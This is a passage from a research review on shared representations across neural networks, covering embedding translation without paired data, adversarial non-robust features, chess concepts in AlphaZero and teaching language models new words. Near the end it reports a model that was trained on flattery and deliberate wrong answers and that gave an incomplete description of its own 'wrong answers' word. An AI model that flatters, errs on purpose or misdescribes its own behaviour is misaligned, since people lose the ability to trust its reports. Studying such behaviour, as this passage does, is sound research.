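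They did not search for the best pairing. Instead, they generated up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy, from completely wrong to almost completely right, and calculated how well the two similarity matrices agreed under each. If relations are a useful guide, more accurate pairings should produce better agreement. The correlation between accuracy and agreement depended heavily on the number of concepts:

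| Number of concepts | Correlation between accuracy and agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

The benefit of larger systems that Goldstone and Rogosky found with artificial points also appears in real data. With only a few concepts, wrong pairings often produced better agreement between the systems than the right one. Adding a third system, based on which sounds occur together in video clips, reduced this problem, especially for small sets. Small sets of the words children learn earliest were also easier to align than small sets of random words.

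Mistakes are much easier to detect when they mix up concepts from different groups. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the agreement by 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for two from different groups, such as pear and violin. The best pairing may therefore match the groups correctly but mix up the concepts within them, as happened with GPT-3.5 and similar colours.

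These results show that relations contain information about the right pairing, but not that anyone could find that pairing. With 59 concepts there are about 10⁸⁰ possible pairings, so even a tiny share of misleading ones would be an enormous number. The main picture system also began with labels for the objects in each photograph, many of them supplied by people, so much of the work of recognising concepts was already done. But Roads and Love report that alignment stayed fairly strong with a network that learned from pixels without labels.

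### Matching words between brains

If concepts are related to each other in similar ways in different people, it should be possible to match them across people using brain activity. Zinszer, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Structural Alignment of Neural Representational Spaces Enables Translation between English and Chinese Words*, scanned 11 native speakers of English and 11 native speakers of Mandarin while they read words in their own language. The seven words of interest were "axe", "broom", "gown", "hoof", "jaw", "mule" and "raft", and their Chinese equivalents.

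The researchers divided the brain into 96 regions. In each region, they calculated how similar each word's activity was to that of the other six, which gave a similarity matrix for every participant. They averaged the matrices within each language group. Then they tried all 5,040 ways of pairing the English words with the Chinese ones and chose the pairing that gave the highest correlation between the two matrices.

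This pairing was correct for all seven words in six regions and for five words in another 11. Five was the threshold for statistical significance after allowing for the number of regions. (Exactly six correct is impossible, because one wrong word always displaces another.) Using the whole brain also gave five correct. A random pairing has a 1 in 5,040 chance of getting all seven right, so even one perfect region out of 96 would have been unexpected.

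The Chinese speakers lived in the United States and knew English, which could have made the groups' brain activity more alike. But the researchers chose seven words that these participants were unlikely to know in English, and on average the participants could translate fewer than two of them. A bigger limitation is that the matrices were group averages, so the experiment suggests that speakers of the two languages have similar relations among these concepts, but not that one could match the concepts of two individuals.

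### Blind matching of vision and language models

Newer tests use the hidden layers of neural networks. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025), the researchers tried to match classes of pictures with their names. For each class, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for several descriptions. They then looked for the pairing that made the distances among the picture averages agree best with the distances among the text averages.

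With ten classes, including airplanes, cats and dogs, most combinations of models matched more than the 10 per cent expected by chance. DINOv2, a vision model that learns from pictures without captions or labels, did best. Paired with suitable language models, it matched 80 per cent of the classes in one collection of pictures and all of them in another. The way a vision model was trained affected the results more than its size did.

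Ten classes are few enough to check every pairing, so Schnaus and colleagues could test whether wrong answers came from the relations or from the search. In one comparison, the pairing that best fit the relations matched every class correctly. Two standard methods that improve a solution step by step, including Gromov-Wasserstein matching with an entropy term, never found that pairing and matched only 34 and 38 per cent of the classes on average. The errors in this case came from the search, which got stuck at a local optimum.

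For larger sets, the researchers developed a method that searches for better pairings while calculating a lower limit on the mismatch of any pairing. A pairing that reaches this limit must be optimal. The method worked for up to 40 classes, but the researchers had used the true correspondences to choose classes on which the vision and language models already agreed well. The results therefore show that some fairly large sets of concepts can be matched, but they don't show that a typical set can. Accuracy also fell as the sets grew, whereas Goldstone and Rogosky's artificial systems became easier to match as they grew. One likely reason is that a larger set of real classes contains more that are nearly alike, and some that the two models represent differently.

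In these experiments, people had already sorted the pictures into classes. Schnaus and colleagues also had an algorithm group the pictures by the similarity of their vectors, and then matched the groups with ten names. The best combination of models gave 51 per cent of the pictures the right name, without any examples of pictures paired with their names. This is far below what ordinary classifiers achieve, but well above chance.

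### Matching by order instead of distance

Separately trained networks are more alike in which concepts they place close together than in the exact distances between them. This is a problem for methods that compare distances directly. Suppose the distances in the second system of the earlier example were squared, giving 4.41, 46.24 and 68.89. The right pairing would then have a mismatch of about 5,253, less than 1 per cent below the figure of about 5,298 for the pairing that exchanges dog and cat. The order of the distances would still be the same in both systems, with dog–cat the shortest and cat–truck the longest. If we replace the distances in each system with their ranks, 1, 2 and 3, the right pairing has a mismatch of 0 and the wrong one has a mismatch of 2.

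Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, applied this idea to the matching of pictures and names. They replaced each similarity with its rank, refined the result using the order of each concept's neighbours, and then searched for a pairing in the same way as before. They also proved that if two systems of at least three concepts put all their similarities in the same order, without ties, the right pairing always has the best score. The table shows how many classes they matched correctly with the search method from Schnaus and colleagues:

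| Number of classes | Using similarities | Using ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 98% |
| 70 | 42% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 79% |

The collection has only 100 classes, so the result in the last row cannot depend on a choice of easy ones. But the vision model in these tests was CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. Language had therefore already influenced how CLIP arranges pictures, even though the researchers gave the matching algorithm no known pairs. The figures show that ranks work better than raw similarities, but they are weaker evidence that vision and language lead to the same relations independently.

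Matching single pictures with their captions is even harder. Averaging many pictures of dogs removes the peculiarities of each photograph, but two single photographs of dogs on grass have nearly the same relations to everything else, so they are hard to tell apart by those relations. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that Gromov-Wasserstein matching and two related methods did little better than chance on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and concludes that a handful of known pairs is necessary. That may be too pessimistic. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) and *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) report approximate matches between pictures and captions without any known pairs, obtained by learning a translation map that also works for new items.

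## Can whole representation spaces be translated without known pairs?

Relational matching pairs the items on two fixed lists. If it matches ten kinds of picture with ten names, the result cannot be used to name an eleventh kind. A translation map is a function that converts any vector in one representation space into a vector in another, so it also works for texts or pictures that were not used to find it. Such a map is easiest to learn from known pairs.

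### Learning a map from known pairs

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors are arranged similarly in different languages. Starting from a dictionary of known translations, they learned a matrix *W* that maps a word's vector in one language close to the vector of its translation in the other. They chose *W* to minimize the total squared error Σ‖*Waᵢ* − *bᵢ*‖², where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the vectors of the *i*-th known pair.

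If the two spaces have the same shape and differ only in orientation, *W* should turn or mirror the space without stretching it. Matrices that do this are called orthogonal, and finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It has an exact solution. We add up the matrices *aᵢbᵢ*ᵀ for all known pairs and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a turn, a stretch along the axes and another turn (either turn may include a reflection):

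Σ *aᵢbᵢ*ᵀ = *U S V*ᵀ, and then *W* = *V U*ᵀ

The solution keeps the two turns and drops the stretch, *S*.

In the earlier example of two networks with two neurons each, dog was at (4, 3) in network A and (−3, 4) in network B. If this is the only known pair, two orthogonal maps fit it: a quarter turn and a reflection. The reflection would send wolf from (3, 4) to (−1.76, 4.68), but wolf is at (−4, 3) in network B, so adding wolf as a second known pair rules out the reflection. The quarter turn then sends car from (−3, 4) to its correct position in network B, (−4, −3), even though car was not a known pair.

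The same reasoning works in larger spaces. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that if two spaces with *k* dimensions differ only by a rotation, *k* known pairs are enough to identify the rotation, as long as the paired vectors span the space. When the spaces match only approximately, extra pairs help average out the errors.

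An unrestricted linear map will always fit the known pairs at least as well as an orthogonal one, but it may do worse on new items. Balestriero and LeCun trained a language model on text alone to turn a caption's vector back into the caption. To describe a photograph, they translated its vector from a vision model into the caption space, using a map fitted on 30,000 captioned photographs from Flickr. On new Flickr photographs, the unrestricted map scored slightly better than the orthogonal one (0.53 against 0.50 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions). On photographs from another collection, the orthogonal map scored 0.80 and the unrestricted map 0.64. The unrestricted map had apparently learned some peculiarities of the Flickr photographs.

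### Describing items by shared anchors

We can also compare two spaces without fitting a matrix. Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022 that we choose some known pairs as anchors and describe every other item by its similarity to them. For an item *z* and anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the description in a model *E* is

*r*(*z*) = [cos(*E*(*z*), *E*(*a*₁)), …, cos(*E*(*z*), *E*(*a*ₖ))]

With dog and car as anchors, wolf is (0.96, 0.28) in both network A and network B, because the cosines between items are the same in each. With enough varied anchors, the list of cosines usually locates an item precisely, so someone who knows only the anchor pairs can match the other items by their relations to the anchors.

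### Word translation without a dictionary

Finding a map without known pairs is less straightforward, because simple statistics are not enough. Balestriero and LeCun point out that if we rescale each language's word vectors to be centred on zero and spread equally in every direction, their averages and spreads stay the same however we rotate them, so we can't use these statistics to find the right rotation. But real vectors also form clumps and gaps. If one space has a tight clump of animals far from a looser clump of vehicles, only some rotations will align these clumps with similar ones in the other space.

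Conneau and colleagues used this kind of information in 2017 to translate words without a dictionary. Their adversarial method trained a discriminator network to distinguish translated vectors from real vectors of the target language, while training the translation map to make them indistinguishable. In 2018, Artetxe and colleagues instead used statistical properties of the words to find rough matches, fitted a map to these matches, used the map to find better matches, and repeated. These methods could be fragile. Hoshen and Wolf, who published a similar approach in the same year, restarted theirs 500 times.

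The methods worked best for closely related languages and often failed for distant ones, such as English and Finnish. This is probably partly because the word vectors of distant languages form different shapes. Finnish often uses endings where English uses separate words such as "in" and "from", so one English noun corresponds to many Finnish forms, each with its own vector. Dar (2025) also notes in *mini-vec2vec* that word-based methods benefit from shared words and similar word frequencies. Distant languages are less alike in both respects.

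### vec2vec

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, moved from single words to whole texts. They worked with embedding models, networks that turn a passage into one vector, mainly so that search engines can find passages with similar meanings. Two such models usually produce incompatible vectors. The researchers gave each model a million passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The two sets shared no passages, so a method that matches items between them would have no correct pairs to find.

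The vec2vec method passes each vector through three networks. An input adapter specific to the source model maps the vector into a new space. A central network, used for both models, then converts it into a shared representation. The target model's output adapter maps this representation into that model's space. Using the source model's output adapter instead should return the original vector.

All of these networks learn together, under four requirements:

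- **Adversarial loss.** Discriminators try to tell translated vectors from real ones in the target space, and to tell which model a vector in the shared space came from. The translation networks learn to make both tasks impossible.
- **Reconstruction.** A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model's space should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated into the other model's space and back again should also come back unchanged. With *F*₁ and *F*₂ for the two directions of translation, the penalty is the average of ‖*F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) − *x*‖².
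- **Preservation of pairwise similarities.** Translation should not distort how similar texts are to each other, as measured by multiplying their vectors.

The last requirement excludes mistakes that the others allow. A map could send texts about dogs to the place for texts about cars, cars to wolves, and wolves to dogs. If the three topics are equally common, the translated vectors as a whole look exactly like real ones, and reversing the map returns every text to its original place. But texts about dogs and wolves, which were close together, are now as far apart as texts about dogs and cars were.

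In one test, removing any one of the similarity requirement, cycle consistency or the discriminator for the shared space reduced the share of correct translations from 91 per cent to about zero.

The researchers measured accuracy by translating the vectors of new passages and comparing each with the target model's vectors for 8,192 passages, including the right one. Across 20 directions of translation between five models, the closest vector belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. Gromov-Wasserstein matching and other standard methods were tested on an easier task, in which both models' vectors came from the same passages, but they found almost no correct matches between models built on different base networks.

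### How much of the result comes from shared origins?

Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as evidence for a "strong" version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In this version, models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data share a universal geometry, which a method can learn and use to translate between their representations without known pairs.

But three of the five models, GTE, Stella and E5, started from the same base network, the language model BERT. Their vectors were already compatible. The researchers checked this by comparing vectors from different models directly, with no translation at all. The table separates the six directions among these three models from the other 14, and shows how often the closest vector was the right one:

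| Texts | Method | Both models built on BERT | Other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | vec2vec | 99–100% | 82–100% |
| Like the training data | No translation | 99–100% | 0% |
| Medical records | vec2vec | 46–100% | 1–60% |
| Medical records | No translation | 59–100% | 0% |

The evidence for a universal geometry therefore has to come from the last column, and it is strong for texts like the training data. Matching the untranslated vectors was no better than random guessing, while vec2vec found the right passage at least 82 per cent of the time. It also translated between GTE and Qwen, a much larger and newer model with more than three times as many dimensions. With 1,024 candidates, it was right 92 per cent of the time in one direction and 88 per cent in the other.

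On medical records, accuracy fell to between 1 and 13 per cent in eight of the 14 directions. When translating from Granite, another of the five models, to GTE, the right record came first only 8 per cent of the time, but its average rank was 346th out of 8,192, compared with about 4,096th for guessing. The translated vectors landed in roughly the right region, but not close enough to the exact record. For models built on BERT, translation sometimes made matching worse. Untranslated vectors from GTE found the right record in E5's space 98 per cent of the time, and translated ones 54 per cent.

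The training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for each pair of models. In a separate check with limited training time, 14 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy for two related models, but only 3 of 15 did for two unrelated ones. Another run may succeed where one has failed, so a failed run does not show that the spaces are incompatible. But anyone with no known pairs would need some other way to recognise the successful run.

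### Translating with a linear map

Dar's mini-vec2vec reaches much the same result without adversarial training, and its map is a single matrix. It uses relational matching to find some approximate pairs and then treats them as if they were known:

1. Subtract the average vector in each space and give all vectors the same length. Divide each space into 20 clusters and calculate the cosines between their centres.
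2. Pair the 20 centres of one space with those of the other so that the two tables of cosines agree as closely as possible.
3. Use the paired centres as anchors, and describe every passage by its similarity to them. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times and join the descriptions, so that a few bad pairings do little harm.
4. For each passage in the first space, find the 50 passages in the second with the most similar descriptions. Average their vectors and treat the result as the passage's counterpart.
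5. Fit an orthogonal map to these artificial pairs with the Procrustes solution.
6. Translate the passages with this map, find their nearest neighbours in the target space, and fit the map again. After many repetitions, use a finer division into 500 clusters to make one last correction.

Pairing 20 centres is far easier than matching thousands of items, and each centre is more stable than any single vector because it averages the vectors of many texts.

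Dar tested the same five models on 60,000 sentences from the collection Jha and colleagues used. In all 20 directions, the closest of 8,192 vectors to each translated vector was the right one 96 to 100 per cent of the time. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. Results barely varied between runs, although translation between GTE and another model, GTR, sometimes produced a poorer map until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30.

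From E5 to GTR, vec2vec scored 82 per cent and mini-vec2vec 96, so most of the earlier errors came from the training method, not from differences between the spaces. The success of a nearly orthogonal matrix also shows that the relation between the spaces is simple. But three of the five models still share a base network, and the test used the same kind of text as the training, so it remains unknown whether a linear map would do better on medical records.

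Finding the right passage also requires much less than a shared geometry. After refinement, the average cosine between a translated vector and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the pair of models. Dar measured it after subtracting the average vector, which lowers the figure. A cosine of 0.5 means that the two vectors are 60 degrees apart, which is still close enough to pick out the target if the other candidates are further away, as random vectors in 768 dimensions nearly always are. A map can therefore choose correctly almost every time while leaving the exact distances quite different, which fits the finding of You and colleagues that networks agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

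### Maps between text and pictures

Jha and colleagues also used vec2vec to translate between the five text-only models and CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. The right passage ranked first between 0 and 72 per cent of the time, depending on the direction of translation. They then translated captions from Granite's space into CLIP's and used them to search for pictures. The right picture was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23 per cent of captions, compared with 75 per cent when CLIP processed the captions directly.

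Balestriero and LeCun had more success by changing how the text model learns. Their text model is a JEPA, a network that learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, in this case two different descriptions of one picture. They looked for a rotation between its space and that of DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, using a method that Schnaus and colleagues had developed for pictures and captions without known pairs. The pictures came from one half of a collection and the captions from the other.

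On average, 1.8 per cent of candidates were closer than the true match. A model of the same size that learned from the same descriptions by predicting the next word failed in half of its runs. On a smaller collection, the JEPA put the right caption first for about 16 per cent of 1,000 pictures, though this figure varied widely between runs. Chance is 0.1 per cent, and none of the other text models tested exceeded 0.3 per cent. The method's own score, calculated without known pairs, identified the best of five runs in all six cases, so it may be possible to choose a good run without them.

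The search for the rotation used no known pairs, but the text model had already received information about pictures during training. That training depended on grouping descriptions by picture, and a captioning system that uses CLIP to process pictures had written most of the descriptions. The experiment shows that a rotation can be found without pairs once the text model has learned from descriptions grouped this way. It is weaker evidence that ordinary text leads to the same geometry as pictures.

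### When training creates the rotation

*DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) explicitly used known pairs. The researchers trained one network on chest X-rays and another on the radiologists' reports, and did the same with optical and radar satellite images of the same places. Each network learned the structure of its own data. A translator layer added to each network learned to map that network's vectors into the other's space, so that a translated X-ray would be closer to its own report than to other reports.

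After training, the researchers used more known pairs to fit a rotation between the two original spaces, leaving the translators out. They then tested it on new pairs:

| Data | Pairs used to fit the rotation | Candidates | Partner in the top ten | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays and reports | 1,859 | 202 | 77–80% | 5% |
| Optical and radar images | 8,000 | 4,000 | 83–84% | 0.25% |

Without a map, results were at chance. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better than the rotation for satellite images and slightly worse for X-rays, so the spaces were related by something close to a rotation.

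The near-rotation between the two satellite networks came mostly from training them together on known pairs. Gokmen and colleagues tested this by training the networks separately, without the translators. A rotation between the separate networks found the partner only 7 to 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for networks trained jointly for the same number of steps. An unrestricted linear map found the partner 28 to 32 per cent of the time, so the separate networks did share some structure. This comparison rests on one run, which also differed in another training setting.

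The design of the translator also affected the outcome. In one version, the translator added its output to the vector it received, so at first it passed vectors on almost unchanged. Training then moved the two networks into the same coordinates, and comparing optical and radar vectors directly, without translation, found the matching image 65 per cent of the time. A translator without this shortcut had to learn the rotation between the two spaces, and they stayed in different orientations.

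### What a translation map carries across

A map can only carry information that the source model has encoded. Gokmen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise land cover types from the radar network's vectors. It scored 76.7 on real radar images and 75.6 on translated optical ones. A classifier for optical images scored 81.7 on real optical images but only 65.2 on translated radar ones, probably because radar images contain less of the information it needs, such as colour.

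A map also does not supply names for what it translates. Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to identify the diseases mentioned in a medical record from its vector alone. They translated the vector into the space of a model they could run themselves, had that model encode 2,673 disease descriptions, and looked for the ten closest. The names came from these descriptions, so the method depends on someone having labelled the target space. For the 14 directions between models with different base networks, at least one of the ten diseases was correct for 9 to 36 per cent of records. With the target model's own vectors for the records, this rose to 76 to 100 per cent.

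Jha and colleagues report that vec2vec's translations preserve the meaning of "alveolar periostitis", a term that never appeared in its training data. This suggests that the map can translate a concept it was not fitted on, because the concept's relations to more familiar ones are similar in both models. It does not show that either model has the concept in the sense that a dentist does. Nor does successful translation show that a direction's label is correct. If two vision models both had a direction labelled "dog" that actually responded to leads and parks, a perfect map would translate one into the other even though the label was wrong in both.

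## What happens when a network's concept has no human counterpart?

Goldstone and Rogosky's matching algorithm could leave a concept unmatched, but a translation map assigns every vector a position in the target space, whether or not anything there plays the same role. Automatic labelling likewise always returns some human word. Translation maps and automatic labelling can therefore both hide the fact that a network has a concept people lack.

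A network's category may cut across several human ones. The "animal" dimension in VGG-16, for example, included cages and wire mesh but left out some animals. Such a category is hard to name, but we can describe it by listing what falls under it. Sometimes people already have a word for the network's concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, suspect that the chess program AlphaZero groups bishops and knights together as "light pieces", which chess players already call "minor pieces".

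A network's category may also be finer than any human word, so every available label covers too much. Human languages differ from each other in this way too. "Affection" is too broad a translation of the Korean word "jeong", which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) mention in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Jeong is an affection that develops only over time and can mix love with hate.

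Finally, the network may track a pattern that people don't perceive at all.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Faint noise can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that this happens because the noise alters genuine evidence that only the network can detect, not because the network malfunctions.

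Let *y* be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let *f*(*x*) be the score that a feature gives to picture *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y·f*(*x*) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most harmful small change *δ* to every picture:

average of [min over *δ* of *y·f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

Suppose ear shape scores 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, while a fine pattern in the pixels scores 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. The adversary can shift either score by 0.5. A cat still scores at least 1.5 on ear shape, but its score on the pixel pattern can fall to −0.3, on the dog side, which makes the pattern a non-robust feature. Both features help to classify ordinary pictures, so training for accuracy alone rewards the use of both.

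To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were almost the only useful information:

1. Take a picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until a standard classifier labels the picture "cat". To a person, it still looks like the same dog.
3. Relabel the picture "cat" and add it to the new training set.
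4. Train a new network on this set, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures from two collections:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
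| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The fixed-rule result is lower than the random-label result but more convincing. With random labels, the altered pictures might still contain a little visible evidence for the new label, and Goh, a critic, showed that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. With the fixed rule, the visible evidence points to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned from ears and tails would call every real dog a cat. The trained network's success must therefore come from patterns that the small changes introduced.

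Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had altered to fool the network ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also most easily fooled by other adversarial examples made for ResNet-50. Separately trained networks therefore seem to learn similar invisible patterns. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because two networks can have similar representations due to features that no person uses.

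### Are these patterns real features?

Some adversarial examples have a different cause. Nakkiran constructed examples that don't fool other networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist.

Others question whether a pattern is a real feature just because it predicts a label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This is close to the reuse test for concepts, because a pattern that helps with one set of labels but is useless for anything else looks more like a quirk of the task than a concept like FUR or WHEEL.

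*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which are highly predictive but easy to disturb. If so, some of these features have a human counterpart that people don't rely on.

The patterns are real in the sense that they predict the labels of pictures the network wasn't trained on. The relabelling experiment doesn't show that they are concepts in any fuller sense, because it involved only one kind of task.

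### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, but DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network repeatedly to evaluate possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether the network had developed human chess concepts. They expressed each concept as a formula that gives every position a number. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with built-in human concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves. They then trained linear probes to predict these numbers from the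 network's activations on positions from human games, using a separate probe for each layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

Probes could eventually read many of the concepts, but in many cases they did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps had passed. From then on, accuracy rose quickly across the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and levelled off in the later ones. Probes trained on the raw board or on an untrained network did much worse, so the trained network's calculations had made the concepts easier to read.

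The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), also used the human concepts to predict the network's forecast of the result. Early in training, the forecast depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but the openings AlphaZero tried and the order in which it tried them did not closely follow the history of human chess.

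The match between AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's concepts was incomplete. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network, then harder. The network may have replaced this notion of a threat with a better one, or it may have begun to store the same notion in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some of its largest errors in 12 positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture the Black queen. Stockfish's formula apparently scored the board as it stood, while the network's activations already reflected the coming capture.

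These probes pass only the readability test. McGrath and colleagues stress that the probes measure correlation, and that their study did not test whether AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose its moves.

### Finding concepts that human games lack

Probes can find only the concepts that someone has already written down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore started from AlphaZero's choices. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction, and that AlphaZero prefers one plan to another because the preferred plan contains more, or less, of some concept.

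To find such a direction, they took the best line of play from the search and a clearly worse one, and recorded the activations at each move *t*, written *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ. They then looked for the vector *v* with the smallest L1 norm that satisfied

*v·z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v·z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

For plans that avoid something, the method reversed the inequality. The two sides must differ by some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The best line produces (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and the worse line produces (2, 1) and then (2, 3). If the best line must score at least 1 higher at each move, the smallest solution is *v* = (1, 0), which gives 3 against 2 at the first move and 4 against 2 at the second. The second neuron gets a weight of zero because the first is enough to separate the two lines. The actual method also used worse lines that branched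 off at later moves, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident.

Most vectors found this way are of no use to anyone, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They collected positions that exemplified the vector and trained another network on them, one that did not yet have the concept. They kept the vector only if this training helped the second network to play similar positions.
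- **Novelty.** They compared the directions that the activations occupy for AlphaZero's games with those for human grandmasters' games, and kept only vectors containing information that the human games lacked.

According to the preprint, the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate vectors and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

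The novelty filter measures what people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents it, rather than what they know. A grandmaster may be familiar with an idea and reject it as too slow. In one example, most players would press their attack on the Black king by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which gives Black time to respond but is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, but say it is difficult to label without oversimplifying. Many bad plans also fit that description, so the concept is narrower than the available words can express.

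### Teaching the grandmasters

If nobody can state a concept, people might still learn it from examples. Schut and colleagues tested this with four of the world's top grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on the new concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint gives the share of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's moves:

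| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. But each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with three equal stages, with 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player solved just one more after the teaching than before.

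The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing AlphaZero repeatedly avoid the obvious attack, for example, they might have started looking for quiet moves. A good control would teach some players one set of concepts and test them on another. If they improved as much as players tested on the concepts they were taught, they had learned AlphaZero's general style.

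### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for such concepts. A word can be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat", whereas a paragraph of description has to be repeated every time. A new word also guards against labelling a network's concept as the human one we hope to find. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether reviews were positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that what the neuron tracks may differ from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

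Hewitt and colleagues concede that longer descriptions in existing words may be able to replace new words, but think they would be too cumbersome for regular use. They also want new words to have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be needed, while "thing" conveys almost nothing.

To teach a language model a new word *w*, they add one vector, *E*_w, to the table that turns words into numbers. They place the word in requests such as "Give me a *w* answer" and pair each request with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts *E*_w alone to favour the first kind of response:

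min over *E*_w of the average loss(request, preferred response, rejected response)

Every other weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

One test aimed to get more varied answers from the language model Gemma. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number, compared with 69 per cent for ten random guesses. Adding a word trained on varied responses made the guesses much more diverse.

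That word taught the model a human concept. To get a concept from the model instead, the researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good, although it had never seen the word negated in training. People could learn something from the results, since the good answers were effusive and the bad example was a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. But the difference in scores is small, and ordinary words like "effusive" and "refusal" can already describe these answers.

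In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They scored each new word by how far it moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the word's training examples, with 100 per cent meaning a full match. Normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so the 98 per cent score for the single-sentence word means that answers averaged about two sentences. The mean score over the seven concepts was 92 per cent, although the word for long answers scored only 36 per cent.

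The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant, and tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the word. Longer descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, while the first synonym the model offered closed only 25 per cent.

A description can pass this check without being accurate. The model described its word for wrong answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, with truncated sentences and missing words. Incoherent answers are usually wrong, so they can score well even though the description doesn't mention deliberate mistakes.

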